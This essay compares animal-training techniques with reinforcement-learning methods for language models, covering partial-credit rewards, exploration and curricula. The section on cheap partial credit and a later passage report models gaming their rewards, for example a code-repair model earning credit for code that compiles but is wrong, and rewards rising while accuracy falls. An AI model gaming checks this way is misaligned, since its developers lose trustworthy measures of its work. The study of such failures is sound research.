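Some questions have so many requirements that almost no answer meets them all. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart problems. Each question came with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should include or avoid. For a question about chest pain, the list might include telling the person to call emergency services. A second language model checked the answer against each item separately.

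The training run produced 6,000 answers, six for each of 1,000 steps. Ahmadi and colleagues later rescored them under several rules. Under pass/fail scoring, only 21 answers would have received a reward, and an answer with 92% of the available rubric score would have received none. Those 21 answers came from at most 21 steps, so at least 979 of the 1,000 steps would have produced no update. Under the graded rewards, 62% of the answers received some reward.

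This comparison rescored existing answers, and the results include no model trained on the pass/fail reward. The comparison shows that such a model would have had very little to learn from, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done.

Accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 36.2% to 50.2% with the graded rewards. The same judge model scored both the training and the test answers, so some of the gain may reflect its scoring biases. A doctor who reviewed 56 of the trained model's answers found 34 clinically acceptable and one unsafe. The doctor did not review the original model's answers, so the review can't show how much the training helped.

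Partial credit alone doesn't explain the gain. Another version of the reward added up the rubric items with fixed weights for importance, and accuracy reached only 39.6%, not significantly better than before training. The difference more likely comes from how the rewards weighted the rubric items and penalized harmful content. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute part of it to a bonus for questions with long rubrics, but the bonus multiplies every reward for a question by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the group's standard deviation. A second graded reward without the bonus also did just as well as the one with it, at 49.8%.

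### Cheap ways to earn partial credit

A model may find a way to earn partial credit that doesn't help with the real task. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix code that would not compile, meaning the computer could not turn it into a working program. A correct repair compiles, but so does code with the faulty part simply deleted. When the model was rewarded only for compiling, the share of repairs that compiled rose sharply and then fell, and correct repairs did not become more common.

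They then gave 0.5 for compiling and another 0.5 if a stronger model judged that the repair did the same thing as a known correct one. Training with this reward raised the share of correct repairs from 38.5% to 48%. In roughly 30% of rollouts, the repair still compiled but was incorrect. Removing the middle reward level of 0.5 made the agent worse at controlling its work and at stopping at the right time, so partial credit was useful here even though the model could already make many complete repairs.

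In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, but advises tying the reward to correctness once the model starts to exploit the partial credit.

Reward and accuracy can move in opposite directions even under pass/fail scoring if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts 50% of a model's answers and 10% of the accepted ones are wrong, so 45% of all answers are accepted and correct. Later it accepts 60%, but 30% of those are wrong. The reward has risen, but the share of answers that are accepted and correct has fallen to 42%.

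*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone cannot show whether the accepted answers were right, because the tasks, answers and scores would look the same either way. In the paper's experiments, separately checking some of the accepted answers provided enough information to reverse the decline. Developers who use partial credit often have an easier check. In the Manufactoria experiment, the share of programs passing every test showed that a rising partial score had not yet led to complete solutions.

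### Rewarding individual steps

Step-level rewards score the steps of a rollout as well as its result, which can help the model learn which steps mattered. In Li and colleagues' code-repair experiment, a stronger model scored each of the agent's actions from 0 to 1. When a rollout had a positive advantage, each action's share of the update depended on how its score compared with the rollout's average. This weighting raised accuracy from 48% to 53% and cut the average number of actions from 23.5 to 17.

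These scores only divide up an update that the final rewards have already produced, so they cannot help a model that never earns a reward. Li and colleagues also scored steps only in rollouts whose code compiled.

A developer can also score a step by restarting the model from that point several times and measuring how often it reaches a correct answer. This needs no judge of individual steps, but the developer learns nothing if all the continuations fail.

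In the ten-step task from earlier, the model gets each step right 15% of the time. After five correct steps, a continuation succeeds with probability 0.15^5, or about one in 13,000. Sixteen continuations would almost certainly all fail, so the five correct steps would get the same score as five wrong ones. The scores become informative near the end of the task. After nine correct steps, 15% of continuations would succeed, but the model gets that far only about once in 26 million rollouts.

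If no rollout has succeeded yet, the developer needs some other way to recognize which early steps to reward. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) turned programming problems into ordinary word problems, ran a correct program for each one and recorded its intermediate results. A reward based on these results can give credit for correct reasoning in an answer that later goes wrong. However, the developer needs a correct program for every problem, and a model that solves a problem differently might not produce the same intermediate results.

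### Comparing responses with one another

Group-relative training with partial credit closely resembles a percentile schedule, which rewards an animal when its response is better than most of its recent ones. Both methods score a response relative to what the same learner can currently do.

| | Percentile schedule | Group-relative training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The learner's last several responses | Other rollouts for the same task |
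| Result | Reward or no reward | A positive or negative advantage |
| Share of responses rewarded | Set by the trainer | Depends on the scores |
| If all responses are equal | The trainer needs a rule for ties | No update |

Suppose eight programs pass 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 of ten tests. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.97, so the program that passes three tests has an advantage of about 1.8. Later in training, eight programs pass 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10 tests. A program that passes eight now has an advantage of about −0.26, and the update makes it less likely. The scoring rule has not changed, but because the model has improved, a program must pass more tests to get a positive advantage, much as a trainer raises the criterion when an animal improves.

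This automatic rise happens only on the scale the developer chose. If the scale measures passed tests and the model finds a trick that passes nine of them, the comparison keeps reinforcing the trick until almost every rollout uses it. A trainer watching an animal can notice such a shortcut and start rewarding something else.

Both methods need measurable differences between responses, and GRPO can exaggerate small ones. If seven of eight answers score 0.50 and the other scores 0.51, the better answer has an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven complete failures. Under a percentile schedule, the reward similarly doesn't depend on how far a response beats the criterion. In language model training, a trivial gain in partial credit can therefore count as much as a first success, and so can random variation in a judge's scores.

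### When to start, raise and remove partial credit

Partial credit is worth using when pass/fail scoring gives almost no groups with both passes and failures, and the failed rollouts differ in useful ways. A developer can check this before training by scoring the same batch of rollouts both ways, as Ahmadi and colleagues did afterwards. It also makes sense to read some of the highest-scoring failures to see whether the model attempted the whole task or avoided the hard part.

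If 3% of rollouts already succeed completely, about one in five groups of eight will contain both successes and failures, so the model can learn from the all-or-nothing reward. Adding partial credit then risks drawing the model toward the easier half of the task. But Sun and colleagues found that a brief period of partial credit made learning faster and smoother even when the model sometimes succeeded at the start, so a short trial may be reasonable.

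The developer should raise the criterion when the partial scores level off or nearly all the rollouts in a group score the same. In a task with two requirements, the developer could stop rewarding the easier one by itself once the model almost always meets it. If 1% of answers still met the harder requirement, about 1% would meet both, and about one in 13 groups of eight rollouts would contain both successes and failures. Shang and colleagues did not test such a switch, but their theory suggests making it early, because the harder behavior can become rarer while the model learns the easier one.

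*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method that gradually shrinks the extra reward during training until only the task's own reward counts. In standard GRPO, however, shrinking partial credit this way would affect only groups that contain a complete success. If all the partial scores in any other group are halved, the mean and standard deviation are halved too, so the scores have the same effect as before. A developer could instead raise the minimum that earns any credit, from a quarter of the tests to half and then to three-quarters, which would be closer to what animal trainers do.

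After a switch to all-or-nothing reward, the average score may stay near zero for a long time, so the developer should count complete successes across all rollouts. During the 450 flat steps in the Manufactoria experiment, the success rate was below 1%, but the model found enough complete solutions to learn from. If the count stays at zero, the developer needs to return to an easier criterion or find another way to produce the first success.

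## Can rewarded variety or easier tasks bring the behavior out without help?

A trainer who never sees the target behavior can reward the learner for trying different behaviors and hope the target turns up. The trainer can also teach easier tasks and hope the skills carry over. Neither approach needs a demonstration, a hint or anyone who can already perform the task.

### Dolphins that invented behaviors

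In the early 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii, wanted to show audiences how they begin teaching a new behavior. At each of four daily shows, they chose a new behavior, marked it with a whistle and gave the dolphin a fish. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) describes how an experienced dolphin named Malia swam fast, rolled onto her back, lifted her tail in the air and coasted across the tank, which nobody had trained her to do. Over the next few weeks, she leapt upside down, swam in a corkscrew and drew long curves in the silt on the tank floor with her back fin.

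Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly (1969) tried to produce the same effect on purpose with Hou, a young dolphin new to experiments. They counted any movement outside normal swimming as new, and planned to reward a new type of response in every session. They could not keep to this plan because Hou tended to circle repetitively when she earned nothing, and they sometimes had to reward old behaviors to keep her responding. Once, when leaping no longer earned fish, she repeated the same loop of leaping and circling 25 times in 12.5 minutes.

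On the 16th day of training, Hou suddenly became very active. She did a midair flip 44 times, along with three other movements the team had not seen before. New behaviors then became much more frequent. Training ended after 33 sessions because the movements had become too complex for the trainers to tell apart and describe.

Trainers have since used similar methods with many species. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Is Both Creative* describes twelve bottlenose dolphins that earned rewards for responding to a hand gesture with varied behaviors of their own choosing. Several invented new behaviors. In *Killer whale innovation*, trainers taught nine killer whales to respond to a similar cue.

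Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, argues that the 1969 report leaves open whether the trainers reinforced novelty itself. Extinction can make behavior more variable, so it could have produced some of Hou's new movements, which the trainers then rewarded one by one. Malia and Hou also had an easier task than most learners in this field, because their trainers accepted any new movement rather than requiring a particular one.

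### Rewarding variety while waiting for a target

Page and Neuringer (1985) rewarded pigeons for variety, using a rule that a machine can apply. The pigeons pecked two keys in eight-peck sequences, and a sequence earned food only if it differed from each of the last n. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, report that the share of different sequences rose as n went from 5 to 25 and fell slightly at 50.

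Eight pecks on two keys allow 256 sequences. A bird that pecked at random would meet even the strictest requirement about 82% of the time, while a bird that always repeated itself would never meet it. Longer sequences made the task easier. A random sequence of four pecks differs from all of the previous five 72% of the time, compared with 98% for a random sequence of eight. As expected, the pigeons earned food more often as Page and Neuringer lengthened the sequences from four pecks to six and then eight.

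Page and Neuringer concluded that reward can strengthen variability just as it can strengthen the force or speed of a response. Nergaard and Holth prefer an explanation based on reward and extinction of particular sequences. A sequence that has just earned food weakens because it cannot earn food again for a while, and one that the bird has not used lately grows stronger because it earns food whenever it occurs. On their account, the bird would keep varying its pecks even if nothing reinforced variety itself. Both explanations require that some sequences keep earning food.

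A learner rewarded for variety varies only what the equipment measures. Pryor and Chase mention an experiment in which budgerigars had to make calls that differed from their recent ones. One bird met the requirement by pecking the chamber wall.

Neuringer, Deiss and Olson (2000) asked whether rewarded variety helps an animal find a particular target. Rats pressed left and right levers, and a target sequence, such as right, left, left, right, left, always earned food. Doolan and Bizo (2013), in *Reinforced Behavioral Variability in Humans*, describe the three conditions:

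- The control rats earned food only for the target.
- A second set of rats could also earn food about once a minute for any other sequence.
- A third set could earn this extra food only for sequences they had seldom used.

The control rats eventually stopped responding. Extra food kept both other groups pressing, but only the rats rewarded for variety showed evidence of learning the longer targets.

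Variety helped here because there are only 32 possible sequences of five presses, so a rat that varied its presses at random would produce the target about once in 32 attempts. Reward could then favor the target, which was rewarded every time, while other sequences were rewarded about once a minute at most.

### Why the method failed with people

Maes and van der Goot (2006) gave students a similar task on two computer keys. The target was 211212, a sequence people in a pilot study had rarely typed. The students who received positive feedback only for the target were the most likely to learn it.

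Doolan and Bizo suspected that procedural differences might explain the conflict with the rat results, so they followed the rat experiment more closely. They assigned 39 students to three groups of 13 and told them to work out the correct sequence. Each student could enter up to 360 sequences in 50 minutes. By the last sixth of the session, the students rewarded only for the target produced it significantly more often than those also rewarded for variety. The students who earned extra points for any sequence did not differ significantly from either group.

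The variety reward kept these students entering more varied sequences than the control group, but the control group didn't need the help to find the target. With 64 possible sequences, someone typing at random would have a better than 99% chance of hitting the target at least once in 360 tries. The students also kept going when they earned nothing, unlike the control rats. Points for wrong answers could easily mislead someone looking for one correct answer.

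A later experiment with a computer game, *Reinforcement of variability facilitates learning in humans* (2018), found that rewarding variability helped people learn, so the earlier failures do not rule out the method for people. Neuringer also concludes in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* that rewarding variability helps learners acquire complex new responses.

Language models keep responding without extra rewards, but they have to search far more possible responses. Twenty choices between two options already allow about a million sequences, and a solution to a hard mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens. Undirected variation is very unlikely to produce a correct solution of that length.

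### Three ways to make a model explore

Qu and colleagues tested three common ways of encouraging exploration on the problems that their 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. None made noticeably more of these problems solvable than ordinary training did.

One method was an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

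If one token has a 97% chance and three others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. If all four are equally likely, it is about 1.39. The bonus rewards higher entropy. Qu and colleagues combined it with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but entropy still rose out of control early in training, and the model never recovered.

The bonus does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so it pushes the model toward more random text even when every rollout fails. Varying every token soon makes the model's mathematics incoherent, whereas a pigeon rewarded for varied pecks still produces valid sequences.

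Qu and colleagues also tried loosening GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 28%, for example, a token with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.28% before the batch stops pushing it upward. A higher limit should let the model learn more from a rare success, but it can't help if no rollout succeeds.

The higher limit increased entropy even when successes were rare. Qu and colleagues explain that a few updates are not enough to make the model reproduce a long, unlikely solution. These updates disproportionately raise the probability of some of the solution's tokens, often words such as "wait" or "maybe" that can lead in many directions. The model becomes less confident in its usual continuations without having learned the new solution, and over many updates its exploration becomes increasingly random.

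The third method rewarded the model for at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k. If a group has n rollouts, the rewards are

correct answer: k/n

wrong answer: (k/n) × ρ

where ρ is the chance that k − 1 answers drawn from the rest of the group include a correct one. Wrong answers share the credit for a success, which gives the model less reason to settle on a single approach.

Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct. With k = 4, ρ is 3/7, so each wrong answer earns 43% as much as the correct one. With k = 8, every rollout earns the same reward, so group-relative training has no differences to learn from. If no rollout is correct, ρ is zero and all the rewards are zero, as before. In the experiments, higher values of k worsened both the success rate per attempt and the share of problems solved at least once. Qu and colleagues conclude that the method can keep a model's approach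 from narrowing on problems it sometimes solves, but can't get the model to start learning on problems it never solves.

A more recent method rewards variety only among correct answers. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, sort the correct solutions in a group by the mathematical steps they contain and give more credit to rare types. Suppose seven correct solutions fall into three types, with four, two and one solutions. Under the method's basic rule, the lone solution gets about twice the usual credit, and each of the four similar ones gets about two-thirds of the usual amount.

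They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 256 attempts at each. The new method solved eight problems that ordinary GRPO missed, and GRPO solved four that the new method missed. Both methods failed on another 39. The gains were largest with many attempts, though they varied across three training runs. Sorting the solutions at random also gave some of the benefit, so part of the gain did not depend on recognizing different approaches.

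This method has no effect unless at least one rollout is correct. Cao and colleagues mention another recent approach, Poly-EPO, which also credits new strategies that lead to wrong answers. That is closer to rewarding a dolphin for any new movement, and it could produce an update even when every answer is wrong. However, a new wrong strategy may be no closer to the solution than an old one.

### The star-graph experiments

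Prakash and Buvanesh built their path-finding puzzle from star graphs, in which several branches run from a central node. The model receives a shuffled-looking list of links between numbered nodes, along with the center and the far end of one branch. It must write out the path from the center to that end. In a small example, the branch runs from node 4 at the center through node 2 to node 7, so the answer is 4, 2, 7.

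The puzzle requires almost no outside knowledge, and its difficulty is easy to adjust. The hard version had ten branches, each ten nodes long including the center. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved it during training with a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

A model that chose a branch at random but could follow any branch to its end would be right 10% of the time. With the five rollouts per group that Prakash and Buvanesh used, about 41% of groups would then contain both successes and failures. Their model never succeeded, which suggests that it could not reliably follow a long branch.

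Three more elaborate methods also stayed at zero.

VinePPO scores each step by restarting the model from the points just before and just after it, much as in the earlier ten-step example. Prakash and Buvanesh used three continuations from each point, and all of them failed, so the reward, which was meant to be dense, was zero at every step.

Rewarding Progress scores each step by having a different model, called a prover, continue from it. A weak prover fails as often as the model in training, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried two stronger ones, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave nonzero scores to roughly 50% and 60% of steps, but the model in training still solved nothing and often filled its answers with repeated words or characters. They suspect that the provers differed too much from this model, since a step may only help a model that can already finish the problem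 from there.

Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model when at least one of N attempts succeeds, much like the pass@k reward that Qu and colleagues tested. When nearly every attempt fails, this method gives the failures very large negative weights. These weights drove the model to repeat the same characters. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model stopped the repetition, but the success rate remained zero.

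The model learned the task with all four methods on small graphs with three branches and paths of three nodes, where it started with a success rate of about 20%, so the methods themselves worked. VinePPO needed fewer updates than the GRPO variant on these graphs, but its step scores could only speed up learning that had already begun, not start it.

### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then returned to the GRPO variant and changed only the training tasks. They mixed the hard graphs with equal numbers of easier ones and kept the reward for a fully correct path.

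| Graphs added to the hard ones | Links in each added graph | What the model learned | Hard graphs solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Nothing | No |
| 5 branches, paths of 2 | 5 | To look up the answer in the list | No |
| 2 branches, paths of 5 | 8 | To check two branches and then answer | No |
| 5 branches, paths of 5 | 20 | To search in a way that carried over | Yes |
| All three kinds | 5, 8 and 20 | To solve every kind | Yes |

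When paths are two nodes long, the target is linked directly to the center, so the model never needs to follow a branch or return from a dead end. When there are two branches, it never needs to search a third. In both cases, the average training reward leveled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

The two-branch graphs probably failed partly because the model still made errors on the longer branches, where it had to pick each link from a list of 90 instead of 8. Checking too few branches can't fully explain the failure, because a model that accurately checked two of ten branches would find the target 20% of the time, which is more than enough for training to continue.

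Solving the graphs with five branches and paths of five seems to have required the whole procedure: following a branch without inventing links, recognizing a dead end, returning to the center and trying another branch. The weaker of the two provers had trained only on these graphs, yet it solved about 65% of the hard ones.

Prakash and Buvanesh explain this in terms of skills. A model that has learned to follow a branch as a unit can search among a few useful procedures instead of discovering every token of a correct answer separately, so it succeeds often enough for training to reinforce the successes. They recommend that developers who don't know which difficulty level is right include every level they have.

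They tested this on one kind of puzzle with one small model, and do not claim it will work for mathematics or programming. The method also needs an easier version of the task that the model already solves sometimes.

### When easy problems got in the way

Qu and colleagues tried the same idea in mathematics and got the opposite result. They trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easy ones, which it initially solved about 30% of the time. The model at first improved faster on the hard problems than it did when trained on them alone, but it leveled off at a lower success rate. With an easier set, which the model initially solved about 60% of the time, it ended up solving even fewer of the hard problems.

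| Training problems | Hard set, success per attempt | Hard set, solved within 16 attempts | AIME 2025, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

The easy problems improved the model's AIME results. With about 1,000 of them, the model could solve a quarter of the hard problems within 16 attempts, up from 7.4% before training, but it rarely solved any of them on a given attempt.

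Part of the loss may come from less practice on the hard problems. If the runs lasted equally long, these problems received about half of the rollouts in the equal mixture and about a fifth in the larger one. Qu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to ray interference, an effect that Schaul and colleagues described in 2019. Training improves fastest where the model already earns rewards, and those improvements can hold back learning elsewhere.

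The simplified model from the discussion of partial credit shows why a language model learns the easy problems faster. If a correct answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, the correct answer's score grows at the rate p(1 − p), where p is its probability. The rate is 0.21 for a problem with a 30% success rate, but about 0.0057 for a problem with a 0.57% success rate, the original model's average on the hard set. The easy problem's score therefore grows about 37 times as fast. This difference would be harmless if the two problems used separate parameters, but a language model uses the same parameters for both, so learning the easy one can make the rare solutions to the hard one even rarer.

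Qu and colleagues isolated the effect by training on one hard problem and one easy one. Adding an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happened with a closely related easy problem. Its main text reports slightly faster learning on the hard problem, but a figure caption reports many more training steps. In both accounts, the model learned the hard problem faster with the related problem than with the unrelated one, although it initially found those two equally easy.

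### Why the two results differ

The best-supported explanation is that the same search solves every star graph, whatever its size, while the mathematics problems often had no procedure in common. Practice on one hard graph therefore helps with the next. Among 256 difficult mathematics problems, one might need an unusual inequality and another a clever way of counting. General practice helped with AIME, but it could not teach every idea the difficult problems required.

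The results with related and unrelated problems support the same conclusion, but similarity has to be judged by what the learner must do. Qu and colleagues chose their problems by comparing numerical representations of the text. By that measure, a star graph with two branches would probably be very similar to one with ten, yet training on the smaller graph taught the model a shortcut that failed on the larger one.

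The kind of task matters partly for the same reason. Generated puzzles often use the same procedure at every difficulty level. Prakash and Buvanesh cite Reasoning Gym, a collection of such puzzles with adjustable difficulty, where training from easy to hard sped up learning. Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles also belong to families with shared rules. Mathematics competitions, by contrast, deliberately include problems that familiar methods do not solve.

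The distance between levels may also have mattered. Qu and colleagues combined problems that the model solved about 30% of the time with problems it had failed 128 times in a row, and included nothing in between. Problems with success rates of 1% or 5% might have helped the model progress. Tong and colleagues' simulated teacher, for example, moved through adjacent levels and went back when performance fell. But a small difference in size is neither necessary nor sufficient for easier problems to help. Training on star graphs with 20 links helped the model solve the hard ones with 90, a bigger jump than from 8 to 20, because the procedure stayed the same.

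The two experiments also differed in how well training on the hard tasks alone worked. With the star graphs it achieved nothing, so adding easier graphs could not make the result worse. But it already worked for about a third of the hard mathematics problems, and adding easy problems could disrupt that progress. Easier tasks may therefore help most when the model never succeeds at the hard task, and do the most harm when it succeeds occasionally and would improve without them. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the other hard mathematics problems stayed unsolved even when easy ones were added.

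A clearer test would use one family of tasks and separately vary whether the easier tasks require the same procedure as the hard ones and how often the model initially solves the easier tasks. It would also need to give each hard task the same number of rollouts in every condition, so that differences in practice couldn't explain the results.

Until someone runs that test, a developer can check for transfer by training a copy of the model on only the easier tasks and then sampling the hard ones. A success rate of even a few percent would give group-relative training some successes to reinforce, and the developer could then reduce the share of easy tasks. If the rate stays at zero, reading some rollouts may reveal a shortcut like the two-branch search. In a mixed run, the developer should track the hard tasks separately, since an average reward of 0.5 can mean that the model solves half the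 tasks at every level or that it solves all the easy ones and none of the hard ones.

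## How do trainers produce the first instance instead of waiting for it?

Trainers often make a new behavior happen by adding temporary help. They can change the animal's surroundings, lead it with food or a target, move its body, or show it what to do. Each method works only if the animal can already do something useful, such as follow food or copy a person. The methods differ in how much of the behavior the animal performs itself, which affects how much it learns.

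### Changing the surroundings

The least intrusive way to help is to change the animal's surroundings. Rosales-Ruiz argues that a trainer needs only an active animal and "an environment that favors the occurrence of the desired behavior". The animal must already make the right kind of movement occasionally, and the trainer arranges the surroundings to make that movement more likely in the right place.

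In *Hand rearing affects emotional responses but not basic cognitive performance*, researchers wanted 32 starlings to peck a lit key. Ten had not started after two days, so the researchers put a partition in the cage to keep the bird close to the key. Nine of the ten began pecking the next day. The last one started only after they taped a mealworm to the key. All ten birds got the partition, so some might have started on the third day without it.

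### Signals that make birds peck

Autoshaping also helped the starlings. In this procedure, the key lights up before food arrives, and the food comes even if the bird never pecks. Brown and Jenkins described it in 1968, after testing whether pigeons would learn to peck a key without the hand shaping that laboratories then used routinely.

According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at least once in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Control pigeons, for which the light did not signal food, did not reliably peck. Food also followed the pecks, so it may have accidentally strengthened later ones, but it can't explain the first peck.

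Autoshaping works here because pigeons eat by pecking, and they peck at a signal for food much as they peck at grain. The same light would probably not make a pigeon press a pedal with its foot. But the method can be practical when the target behavior is close to the way a species feeds. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* reports that trainers used it to make penguins spend more time at a feeding device in their pool, and so more time swimming.

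### Leading with food

Oregon Humane Society's *How to Teach Your Dog Something New* tells owners to teach a sit by holding a treat at the dog's nose and slowly drawing it up and over the head. As the nose goes up, the hindquarters go down, and the owner marks the sit with a "yes". This method, called luring, works only if the animal follows food and following it produces the behavior, so a treat can lead a dog into a sit or through a tunnel but can't get it to sneeze.

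Trainers often mix luring with shaping. The animal behaviorist Patricia McConnell wanted a parrot named George to hang from a hula hoop by his beak. On the first few trials, she showed him food in her hand to draw him toward the hoop. She also rewarded him for walking closer, raising his head, touching the hoop and then holding it for an instant.

Rosales-Ruiz objects to luring. He groups it with experiments in which Konorski and Miller gave a dog a shock that made it lift its foot, then offered food. Following Skinner, he argues that a trainer doesn't need to make an animal do anything. But the comparison with shock is weak, because a dog that follows a treat moves voluntarily. Luring is also sometimes the fastest method, as with the starling that ignored the key until there was a worm on it.

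### Following a target

A target leads an animal as a lure does, but the animal first has to learn to touch it. Keller Breland, who had helped Skinner teach the pigeon to bowl, developed the method with Marion Breland-Bailey in the 1940s. After teaching a chicken to peck a black spot for a piano-playing act, they found they could attach the spot to anything they wanted the chicken to peck.

In *Loading the Problem Loader*, Ferguson and Rosales-Ruiz (2001) used a target to train five mares that took up to three hours to load into a trailer. People had previously forced all five into trailers with whips and ropes. In baseline sessions, a trainer led each mare to the trailer and told her to "step up". None got further than putting her front legs inside.

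The trainers first worked in an open field, with a red pot holder as the target. They held it 30 to 60 centimetres from each mare's nose, clicked when she touched it and gave her food. All five mares learned this in the first session. The trainers then put the pot holder on the ground, in trees and on fence posts. A mare moved on to the trailer only when she responded within five seconds on 90% of trials over five sessions.

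At the trailer, one trainer led the mare while another held the target inside. After each success, the second trainer moved the target about 30 centimetres further in. If the mare backed out before touching the target, the trainer left it where it was. This method combined prompting with shaping, since the target drew the mare forward and its position set the criterion.

The mares earned food for touching the target, but they were long enough to reach it at the front of the trailer with their hind legs still outside. Ferguson and Rosales-Ruiz therefore laid a railroad tie against the back of the trailer as extra floor, so that a mare had to bring all four legs in to reach the target. Four of the mares then learned to load completely.

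The fifth horse, Fancy, took the longest to train. A second extension did not help, and a time limit on each attempt made her respond more promptly but did not get her all the way in. She loaded as soon as the trainers put another horse in the other side of the trailer, and she continued to load after they took it away. The other horse may have calmed her, or she may have copied it.

Ferguson and Rosales-Ruiz started trailer training after 10 baseline sessions for one mare, 13 for two others and 16 for the last two. Each mare improved when her own training began, so the passage of time is an unlikely explanation. All five also loaded for a new trainer and into a different trailer. But the study didn't train any horses without the target, so it can't show how much the target added to the food and the small steps. The mares had also been in trailers before, so the training restored a behavior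 they were refusing rather than creating a new one.

Later studies leave the same question open. In *Using differential reinforcement to improve equine welfare*, four more horses learned to load through target training and shaping. In *Transportation to the Slaughterhouse*, all 18 horses in a target-training group learned to load themselves within six weeks, but the 14 horses in the control group received no training.

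Hendriksen, Elmgreen and Ladewig (2011), in *Trailer loading of horses*, made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning 12 horses with severe loading problems to target training or to the traditional method, in which the trainer pulls on a rope or taps with a whip until the horse complies. They concluded that target training was more efficient and less stressful, although one horse wasn't interested in the treats and did not learn. The study is good evidence against using pressure, but it doesn't show whether a target works better than shaping alone.

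### Moving the learner's body

A trainer can produce a movement by moving the animal through it. The psychologist Edward Thorndike tested whether animals learn from this in work he published in 1898. He shut hungry animals in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or worked a latch. If an animal failed to get out by itself, Thorndike reached in, took its paw and operated the mechanism with it. The animal then went out and ate. He did this between 30 and 141 times in each of ten tests, mostly with cats and dogs, and left the animals alone at intervals to try for themselves, but none of them learned to open the box.

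These were hard cases, because Thorndike had chosen animals that had already failed, some for almost an hour. But he also guided cats in boxes that were new to them, and they learned no faster than cats without guidance. Most of the guided cats that escaped used a movement of their own. For example, he repeatedly pushed a button around with the cats' right paws, but one cat learned to claw at the top of the button and another to push it with its nose.

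In a smaller experiment, Thorndike compared cats that walked into a box with cats that were put into it. He guided three cats toward the doorway so that they walked in themselves, then let them escape and eat. They began to go in without him after 18, 26 and 37 trials. He dropped three other cats in through a hole in the top, and they also escaped and ate. None of these went in by itself, even after 50, 60 and 75 trials. The comparison is not quite fair, since walking through a door comes more naturally to a cat than dropping through a hole, but it supports Thorndike's conclusion that an animal has to start a movement itself to learn it.

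When a trainer uses a lure or a target, the animal moves itself, so the reward has a behavior to strengthen. If the trainer moves the animal's paw instead, the animal may have done nothing that the reward could strengthen. Similarly, a language model that receives a hint still has to write the answer itself, whereas an example answer is written by someone else.

Some later trainers did use physical guidance with apparent success. The teachers of a chimpanzee named Nim molded his hands into signs from American Sign Language, and he began to make signs himself. But his teachers also signed to him and to each other, so he may have learned partly by watching.

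Physical guidance is common in teaching people. *Training Compliance Control Yields Improvements in Drawing* explains that a learner must produce a rough version of a movement before practice can improve it, and that children often can't produce one. Teachers and therapists therefore move the child's limbs, hoping the child will then produce a version close enough to practice.

People do seem to learn something this way. In *Proprioceptive short-term memory in passive motor learning*, a robot moved each participant's forearm along a set path 30 times, and afterwards the participants reproduced the path more accurately. However, they had made the movement themselves five times beforehand, which could account for some of the improvement. Unlike Thorndike's cats, they also knew they would have to reproduce the movement.

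However, active practice can teach more. *Short-Term Reproduction of Active Movement with Visual Feedback and Passive Movement* describes an experiment in which people learned to move both hands in a pattern. They learned the speed of the pattern equally well with active and passive practice, but active practice was better for learning to time one hand against the other. *Active Prospective Control Is Required for Effective Sensorimotor Learning* (Snapp-Childs, Casserly and colleagues, 2013) also compared the two and concluded that people need to control the movement themselves to learn it effectively.

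*Active robotic training improves locomotor function in a stroke survivor* notes that too much guidance can temporarily improve performance while impairing learning. A common explanation is that patients stop participating actively when a robot does the walking for them.

### Showing the learner what to do

Research has shown that dogs can learn an action by seeing it done, at least after they have learned to copy. Thorndike had earlier concluded that neither cats nor dogs learn this way.

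In the "Do as I do" method, a trainer performs an action that the dog already knows, says "Do it!" and rewards the dog for doing the same. After practice with a few familiar actions, the dog can copy new ones. In *The ‘Do as I Do’ as a new method for studying imitation*, Fugazza and Miklósi trace the method to work with a home-raised chimpanzee in 1952. Researchers have since used it with orangutans, dolphins, parrots and killer whales.

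Dogs trained this way can copy an action up to ten minutes after seeing it, and some can do so a day later. They also succeeded when the person giving the command did not know which action they had seen. That person could not have given them clues, so the dogs must have remembered the demonstration.

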